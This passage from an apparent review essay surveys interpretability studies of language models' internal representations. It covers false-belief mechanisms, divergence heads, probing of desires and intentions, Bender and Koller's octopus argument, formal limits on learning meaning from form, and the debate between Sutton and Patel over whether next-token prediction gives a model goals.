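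4. Between layers 52 and 56, that tag acts as a pointer in turn and retrieves the word "coffee" itself.

The matching uses the ordinary attention calculation. If $p$ is the pointer at the last token and $a_i$ the address at an earlier token $i$, the head's attention to that token depends on

$$(W_Q\,p)^\top(W_K\,a_i)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training. The result is large when the tags match.

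The best evidence comes from an intervention that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and with new drinks. In this story, the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last token from the model's run on this story into its run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. When they copied it at any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the vector contained only the tag "first drink", and beer was the first drink in the original story.

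This lookup of who filled what would work equally well for a question that didn't mention beliefs. Belief becomes relevant when the story specifies whether one character can observe the other. When asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer" if she can see Bob's actions and "unknown" if she can't.

In layers 10 to 23, the model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own tag. Later tokens use this tag to look back and retrieve information about the observed character, probably that character's order tag. To test this, the researchers replaced activations with those from a story in which the character could see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens had no effect, but replacing both changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This is what one would expect if retrieval requires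 the later tokens' copy of the tag (the pointer) to match the visibility sentence's copy (the address).

Each experiment used 80 examples, all of which the model answered correctly, and the prompt included instructions for when to answer "unknown". Characters in these stories may not know what a container holds, but none of them has a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalizes to the set of stories that includes Noor's.

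The researchers suggest why training would produce lookbacks. While processing a story, a model can't determine which facts it will need later, so it is useful to store addresses next to facts that might matter. Next-token training can produce this preparation for later tokens through pre-caching and circuit sharing.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

If a model can answer theory-of-mind questions by looking up information, it may not need a mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing false beliefs with two other things that can be out of date.

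In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. Each story has a second version. In the belief story, Alice sees Bob move the truck, and in the photograph story, the picture is taken after he moves it.

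The third task is a short Python program. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list `a`, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so the change appears in `b` too. The question is about an item in `b`, and the copied list corresponds to the outdated belief.

To find the attention heads responsible, Sahin and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts, moving one head's output at the last token from the first prompt to the second. Let $m$ be the model's score for the answer that the replacement should produce, minus its score for the originally correct answer, both before conversion to probabilities. The effect of head $h$ is

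$$s_h=m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}}$$

Some pairs of prompts differed only in the answer. Others had the same answer, but the belief, photograph or list was out of date in one prompt and current in the other. The heads that mattered for this second difference were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both differed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. The researchers found the same division in Gemma-2-27B-it.

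The earlier group, called divergence heads, was much the same in all three tasks. The correlation between the heads' effects in the belief and code tasks was 0.87, or 0.90 with negative effects set to zero. The correlation between the belief and photograph tasks was lower, about 0.76. If these heads depended on the usual plot of a false-belief story, one would expect their effects to be more similar between the two kinds of story than between a story and a program.

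A few heads with large effects can dominate such correlations, so a transfer test is more convincing. For each task, Sahin and colleagues calculated how the outputs of 22 divergence heads differed between outdated and current cases. They then used these differences from one task as directions to push the model towards the wrong answer in another. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the tested task's own directions.

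| Directions taken from | Tested on beliefs | Tested on photographs | Tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. But only about a quarter to two-fifths of the effect transferred from photographs to code or from code to photographs, so the heads probably also carry information specific to each task.

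### What the mismatch signal does

In every belief and photograph story, the outdated answer was the first place mentioned, so a head that only marked the first place could appear to detect outdated information. Sahin and colleagues used the programs to rule this out, since they could move the answer there by adding unrelated text. The divergence heads' outputs still differed mainly by whether the list was a copy. Replacing those outputs also worked about as well when the answer was at the same position in both programs.

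In another set of programs, the heads distinguished a copied list from a renamed one even when the item in question hadn't changed. They seem to mark that `b` is separate from `a`, whether or not the two differ on that item. The equivalent in a story would be a signal that Alice is no longer learning what happens to the truck, which isn't quite the same as a signal that she is wrong.

This signal partly controls which location the later heads attend to. In false-belief stories, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When the researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the residual stream, the heads attended more to the current location than to the old one.

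The answers changed much less. Accuracy on the false-belief stories fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as after a push in a random direction. Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random direction reduced it to 85.8%. Restoring the later heads' original attention queries undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference on the false-belief stories and 58% on the true-belief stories. The model must therefore have other routes from the mismatch to the answer.

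Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence heads determine whether the model needs the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves it. Two other studies, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), also attribute the separation between belief and reality to a shared routing mechanism.

### No theory of mind, or a general way of having one?

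One reading of these results is that the models have no theory of mind. They check whether something is out of date, and the check works the same way for a photograph, which has no beliefs. On this reading, success at false-belief tasks is little evidence of how a model would handle other mental states, such as a person's reasons for wanting the tacos. Sahin and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the models reason about minds.

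The other reading is that using a general mechanism to work out what Alice believes is one way of having a theory of mind. Any system that passes the test has to keep what Alice thinks happened separate from what actually happened, and it would be wasteful to learn this separately for people, photographs and lists. A person who used the same ability to reason about photographs or lists would still be reasoning about Alice's belief.

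The computation before the mismatch signal matters because it differs between tasks. A photograph is out of date if someone took it before the change, and a Python list is separate if the program copied it. For Alice, the model has to use the fact that people who drive away can't see what happens after they leave. This link between seeing and knowing is specific to minds, and models made many of their mistakes on it in Ullman's stories about transparent containers. Sahin and colleagues replaced head outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their main experiment could easily miss this earlier computation.

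They compare their results with studies of the human brain. Two regions, the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, are consistently active when people reason about mental states. The temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, which Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher interpreted in 2003 as evidence of machinery specialized for reasoning about minds. Later researchers asked whether the difference might instead reflect demands on working memory.

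Activity in the right temporoparietal junction also reflects what someone believes, whether or not the belief is true. The divergence heads instead respond to whether something is out of date, even when it is not a belief.

But the method for finding divergence heads could not have found a component that responds to all beliefs. Both prompts in a pair concern a belief, so a head that only detected the presence of a belief would have the same output for each, and swapping the outputs would change nothing. This weakens the contrast with the brain. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have circuits specific to beliefs.

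### Desires and intentions

False-belief stories make the character's goal obvious, so these mechanisms reveal little about how a model infers what someone wants. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for representations of speakers' desires and intentions as well as their beliefs. In the dialogues they used, two people divide food, water and firewood for a trip, or one person tries to persuade another.

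The researchers call their method causal tracing. They run the dialogue through one copy of the model and insert its activations from a single layer into a second copy. They then ask the second copy a question, such as how much each person wants the firewood. If it answers correctly, they conclude that the layer contains the information.

The second copy of Llama correctly identified the first negotiator's desires 41% of the time with activations from layer 2 and 2% of the time with activations from layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude from results like these that models encode mental states mostly in their early layers.

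That conclusion doesn't follow, because the second copy is a complete language model, which makes it an extreme case of an overly powerful probe. Activations from an early layer are still close to the original words, so the second copy can recover the dialogue from them and infer the answer itself. Even layer 0 gave 37%, compared with the 40% reported for the base condition, which didn't use layer-by-layer tracing. The low scores for late layers may only mean that the second copy can't use activations in that form.

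Li, Shi and Deng also trained linear classifiers, which extracted the most information from early layers too. This is better evidence, but it may partly reflect the wording of the dialogues, since people who want firewood often say so. Zhu and colleagues found little information about story characters' beliefs in the earliest layers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reported the same for models that process video as well as text, in which probes could detect beliefs from the middle layers onwards.

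The study also describes intentions as harder to represent than beliefs or desires. Llama's scores for intentions were the lowest in the negotiations, at around 15%, but in the persuasion dialogues, the intentions of the person being persuaded were the easiest to decode, at 88%. These differences may come more from the questions and the possible answers than from the mental states.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the early layers with labelled desires, beliefs and intentions. The second copy's accuracy on the persuader's desires rose from 51% to 99%, and human judges rated Llama's understanding of the other negotiator at 0.49 out of 1, up from 0.17. Next-token prediction alone doesn't use such labels, so these gains are evidence only of what extra training can add.

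### The missing base models

Of these studies of activations, only the one by Bortoletto and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones. Zhu and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues, Sahin and colleagues, and Li, Shi and Deng all used models tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, so their results can't establish whether pretraining produced the mechanisms or whether post-training created or strengthened them.

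Models' answers on theory-of-mind tests give some reason to think that much of their ability comes from pretraining. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, an earlier study found that instruction-tuned models outperformed children on theory-of-mind tasks and base models did not. But that study compared almost no base models with their own tuned versions. When Trott and colleagues made that comparison across 41 models, tuning had no significant effect. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed the OLMo 2 models through pretraining and found that, before any post-training, larger models were more accurate on false-belief passages.

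The mechanisms also seem like ones that next-token training would reward. Base models train on a lot of code, and predicting a program's output often requires knowing whether a list is a copy. Prakash and colleagues cite an experiment in which a transformer trained on simple programs first relied on shallow shortcuts, then learned a systematic way to look up variables.

Researchers could test this directly by repeating Sahin and colleagues' head replacements on OLMo 2 at different points in pretraining. The unfinished passages that Trott and colleagues used would work well for this test.

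## When a representation counts as understanding

Two people can agree on the results of every experiment done on Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it understands Othello. Better experiments could settle some disagreements of this kind, but not those that depend on what "meaning", "belief" and "goal" require.

### Can form alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that it can't. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions $E$ and communicative intents $I$:

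$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation $M$ between expressions and communicative intents. A pair $(e,i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$, and understanding $e$ means working out $i$ from it. The paper argues that a system trained only on form has too little information to learn this relation, because intents are about things outside language.

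They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can only answer "Cool idea, great job!" When she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

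Bender and Koller's octopus story combines a claim about reference with a claim about behaviour. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. They also argue that because people always have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, and a sensitive enough test would reveal that it doesn't understand.

The claim about behaviour has held up badly. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves even after researchers edited its internal representation of the board into positions that no game can reach, so it wasn't relying on memorized replies. But the experiment doesn't test the claim about reference, because nothing in it connects words to the things they refer to.

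Another of their examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs. They say it could not learn to run a program, because the code contains no information on how to execute it. The Othello network is a reason to doubt this. Its training data listed only the moves, not the discs they flipped, but it learned the flips from their effect on later moves. Code contains similar clues, since what a programmer writes on one line depends on what the earlier lines do. Jin and Rinard's robot programs don't test whether code alone is enough, because their network also received the state of the robot's world before and after each program.

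Bender and Koller describe a result that would seem to contradict their claim, in which a model trained only on separate texts in each language translates accurately. But they then suggest this might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, their claim no longer depends on evidence about behaviour.

Another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, is that the words in a model's training text have a history that connects them to the world. People can refer to Aristotle without having met him because they inherited the name from others who had. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts in the same way. Reference would then be easy to achieve, but it would reveal little about the octopus's internal representations.

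### What the formal results rule out

Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what a learner could get from assertions. In a program, `assert x == y` reveals that two expressions have the same value without revealing the value. Their idealized learner can ask, a finite number of times, whether two expressions are equal in a given context. It has to give each expression $e$ a representation $r(e)$ from which a fixed procedure can determine, for any context $\kappa$, whether

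$$v(e,\kappa)=v(e',\kappa)$$

where $v$ is the true value. They call this semantic emulation.

If every expression has the same value in all contexts, the learner can succeed. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and represents $e$ by the first one that equals it. If "5" comes early enough, it will represent both "2+3" and "4+1". But if values depend on context, as the value of a variable does, no algorithm works for some classes of languages. The learner has to choose $r(e)$ after finitely many questions, and two expressions may differ only in a context it hasn't tried.

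The negative result depends on requiring the learner to be right in every context and for every language in the class. A network that is right in nearly all the contexts it meets would still fail. Networks learn almost perfectly how Othello moves change the board, even though each move's effect depends on all the earlier moves. The positive result assumes that the learner can get an answer to any query, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Even a learner that succeeds learns only that expressions such as "2+3" and "4+1" are equivalent, which Bender and Koller would not count as meaning.

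Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, instead ask how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning $M$ from an utterance $U$ without its context $C$. The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The first is ambiguity that remains even in context. The second is what the context reveals and the utterance doesn't. For a finite set of possible meanings $\mathcal M$, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one satisfies

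$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$.

They borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to mean "Bring me the stone slab." Suppose that, without context, the shout is equally likely to have any of four meanings. Then $H(M\mid U)$ is 2 bits, and the formula gives a maximum $p$ of 25%, which no amount of training can raise. But a workmate who can see what the builder is doing may easily understand the shout.

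However, their "context" includes the earlier conversation, which a language model usually receives as part of its input. If a speaker has just mentioned that the wall is one slab short, the model can use that. The model is limited by the uncertainty that remains after all the text it has read, and the same limit applies to a person reading a transcript. The bound therefore describes how much can be inferred from the text, just as nobody can identify the agent's door with more than 90% confidence after one step in the corridor. It doesn't show that models infer less from a text than human readers do.

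### When an internal state is about something

Many philosophers explain representation without appealing to communicative intent. On one popular account, internal states represent things outside the system partly because relations among the states match relations among the things. The taxi network has such a correspondence. Beckmann and colleagues used its internal directions for intersections to predict the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections, with an $R^2$ of 0.988. Predictions from an untrained network were much less accurate.

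Correspondence is not enough, because it is too easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

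- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing has to respond to the internal relations. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but the brain doesn't process those differences, so they represent nothing.
- **Success relevance:** the system has to do better at its task because the correspondence is close.

Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the taxi network uses its geographical layout, so that correspondence hasn't passed the test. There is stronger evidence for the directions for individual intersections. Changing them changed the next move, and strengthening the correct one made more rides legal, which is good evidence of success relevance. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network meets both the correspondence and exploitation conditions.

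Success relevance also requires deciding what the system's task is, which Williams determines from the system's history. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the behaviour persists because those things have usually been food, so success for the frog is catching food. Pretraining shapes a model by how much probability it gives to the token that came next. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people, not having heard, kept writing "Warsaw", a base model that predicted "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still have predicted successfully. Training on human ratings can change the task, because people rate answers partly by whether they are true.

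A base model that names Warsaw as Poland's capital might be using a correspondence with word statistics rather than with geography. The two can differ, because a country's name may appear more often with a large city, such as Sydney, than with its capital. Williams proposes strengthening each correspondence separately to see which improves the model's predictions more. In a study he discusses, two models became worse at naming a city's country after their activations were pushed away from the city's true coordinates. But the study didn't test whether word statistics could explain the models' answers, and it scored those answers by whether they were true, which Williams considers the wrong measure for models with no training on human feedback.

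For Othello, the network's legal predictions on impossible boards already count against the rival explanation.

An internal state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. One argument is that training gives a state the function of representing $X$, so the state is in error if it activates when $X$ is absent. Many of the taxi network's illegal moves fit this description because they come from mistaking one intersection for another. These errors are further evidence that the network's directions for intersections represent places.

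### Belief, from the inside and the outside

Belief is a more demanding notion than representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal record of what is true:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, for example.
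- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing outputs.

Several of Laubrock's base models gave answers that didn't reflect what probes could read, which illustrates why use is a separate standard. The Othello board does well on accuracy and use, but uniformity hardly applies because its network handles only one subject. These standards also concern what the model itself treats as true, whereas a representation that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk concerns Noor's belief.

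The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals, whatever its internal structure, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

On this view, how a system responds to disturbances is especially important. In the corridor, attributing a goal predicts behavior better than counting steps only once a wall forces a detour. The taxi network trained on random walks recovered from repeated detours more often than not, while the one trained on shortest paths almost never did. "It is trying to get to the destination" therefore describes the random-walk network better, even though it wanders and the shortest-path network looks more purposeful.

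The standard objection to Dennett's view comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would behave like a person with beliefs while only looking up entries in a table. A defender can answer that no real machine could store a table that large, so success in enough new situations is good evidence of more than lookup. But a small network tested on familiar sequences may well be using a table, and only testing it in new situations or examining its internals will show whether it is.

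### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three grades of understanding rather than asking whether a model understands or not. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they identify each grade by the mechanism behind it.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. One example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is its name, a description in another language or a picture. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

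State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and, at its best, keeps track of those facts as they change. Beckmann and Queloz put Othello-GPT in this category. They consider the objection that a climate model also contains jet streams, since an expert could detect them in its activity, but doesn't understand them. They reply that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and that this representation affects its moves. They also found that the directions representing neighbouring squares tend to lie close together, in a rough grid. This finding is weaker support because earlier researchers had found a fainter version of the pattern even with random data, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses it.

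Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule that connects them. The clearest case is a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new sums almost perfectly. Researchers found that it treats each number as an angle and adds angles with the identity

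$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

where $\omega=2\pi k/113$ for a whole number $k$. It does this for five values of $k$ and scores each possible answer $c$ by how close $\omega(a+b-c)$ is to a full turn. Only the right answer scores highly for all five.

This example also complicates the idea that prediction alone produces understanding. The memorized table already gave the right answers for the training sums, and the model moved to a general rule only when training included weight decay, a penalty for large parameters. Some of the pressure towards that rule therefore came from outside the prediction loss.

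Large models combine such mechanisms with many cruder ones, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". For instance, researchers found a circuit that evaluates the logic of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises are implausible. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that we have more reason to trust people's understanding because people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. That seems a good argument about trust, but it doesn't show that the logic circuit involves no understanding.

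Their account gives some content to Williamson's claim that very good prediction requires "some sort of understanding". It also supports Keller and Eisenmann's view that a simple training objective doesn't rule out cognition, because the objective leaves open how the network achieves it. But on this account, "understanding" has a much weaker meaning than it does when we apply it to people.

### Representing a goal and having one

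A detective who works out that a suspect is heading for the airport represents the suspect's goal without sharing it. A network does the same if it infers an agent's destination and uses it to predict the agent's next step.

The distinction is harder to draw when the network generates the steps itself, because the inferred goal then determines what it does. Kobayashi and colleagues' network steers around walls to red and then to blue when a controller for "red, then blue" is active. It has a goal in the limited sense that its behaviour is directed at a result, but the goal belongs to the kind of agent whose behaviour it is continuing, and switching controllers immediately replaces that goal. A goal of the network's own should persist when the text is about someone else. Marks and colleagues used a coin-flip test to look for that kind of persistence, and found a clear preference in the assistant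 but typically little in its base model.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that next-token prediction provides a goal. When Patel suggested in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that next-token prediction was itself the goal, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but that nothing in its training defines the right thing to say or lets it find out what its words would lead to.

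Sutton is right about how the training works. The next token comes from an existing text, whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to make its predictions come true. If accurate prediction were its goal, as winning is for a chess player, it might steer a conversation towards predictable text, but next-token training never rewards that. Williams calls next-token prediction the "function or goal" of a purely pretrained model, but he means the function that training has given it, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A heart doesn't aim at anything, so Williams and Sutton can both be right.

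Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, replied that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. There is some mathematics behind this. Suppose a model picks a token at random from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the actual token $x$. The expected reward is $p_\theta(x)$, and its gradient is

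$$\nabla p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$$

Next-token training follows $\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$, which for any single token points in the same direction as the reinforcement learning update and differs only in size. But a one-token episode ends before the choice can have consequences, which Sutton thinks are missing from next-token training.

Other replies question whether an intelligent system needs its own goal. In the comments on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, one reader points out that an intelligent servant could pursue someone else's goals. Another argues that a system can learn powerful abstractions by reducing prediction errors, without any reward. Kobayashi and colleagues' results support the second reply, since their network learned usable subgoals from records that contained no rewards.

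Those records also contained what the agents observed after each action, so the network was predicting what would happen as well as what an agent would do. Sutton's complaint that models predict only what people say is therefore partly a complaint about training on text. But a network trained only on an expert's choices can badly misjudge its own, as in the example of the prize and the frog. That supports Sutton's view that an agent has to learn from the results of its own actions.

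The best reply to Sutton may be that training with rewards can come after next-token prediction. When Patel mentioned models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. He objects to next-token prediction as a foundation for intelligence, though in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. None of this counts against the claim that a predictor can represent other people's goals.

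### Four cases

The table applies the criteria to four of the best-studied cases. "Belief or goal" is what someone who follows Dennett might attribute.

| Case | Correspondence | Use by the network | Belief or goal | Next-token training alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Strong: probes read 99.6% of squares | Strong: editing the board changes the predicted moves | A belief about the board | Yes |
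| Hidden subgoals of grid agents | Partial: probes are right about half the time | Strong for the controllers, which may not act on what the probes read | The goal of the agent being continued | Yes |
| Taxi compass | Strong: typically within about 18° of the true bearing | Strong: most long rides fail without it | A goal of reaching the destination | Yes |
| False-belief mechanisms | Partial: they mark outdated information, including photographs | Partial: changing them shifts some answers | A belief about what someone else believes | Unknown |

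More evidence could change two of these rows. For the hidden subgoals, researchers could push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the agent changes course. If it did, the evidence would be nearly as strong as it is for the Othello board. For false beliefs, researchers could test base models to fill in the last column, and use stories about transparent bags or flowers left in plain view to find out how far the mechanisms extend.

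The remaining dispute about the Othello board is mostly about definitions. Bender and Koller allow that language can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and file systems, and a game board seems no different. In that sense, the network learned about something beyond form by training on form alone. But the program that chose the moves at random had no intentions to convey, so by their definition the network has not learned meaning. Both conclusions are correct, but only the first concerns what training on form can achieve.

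The evidence about the taxi compass is also clear, and the dispute is over whether to call the compass part of a goal. Dennett's test supports calling it that, at least on ordinary rides, but Sutton's does not, because the network's choices during training never affected where a taxi went. The network also could not have inferred a driver's goal from random walks.
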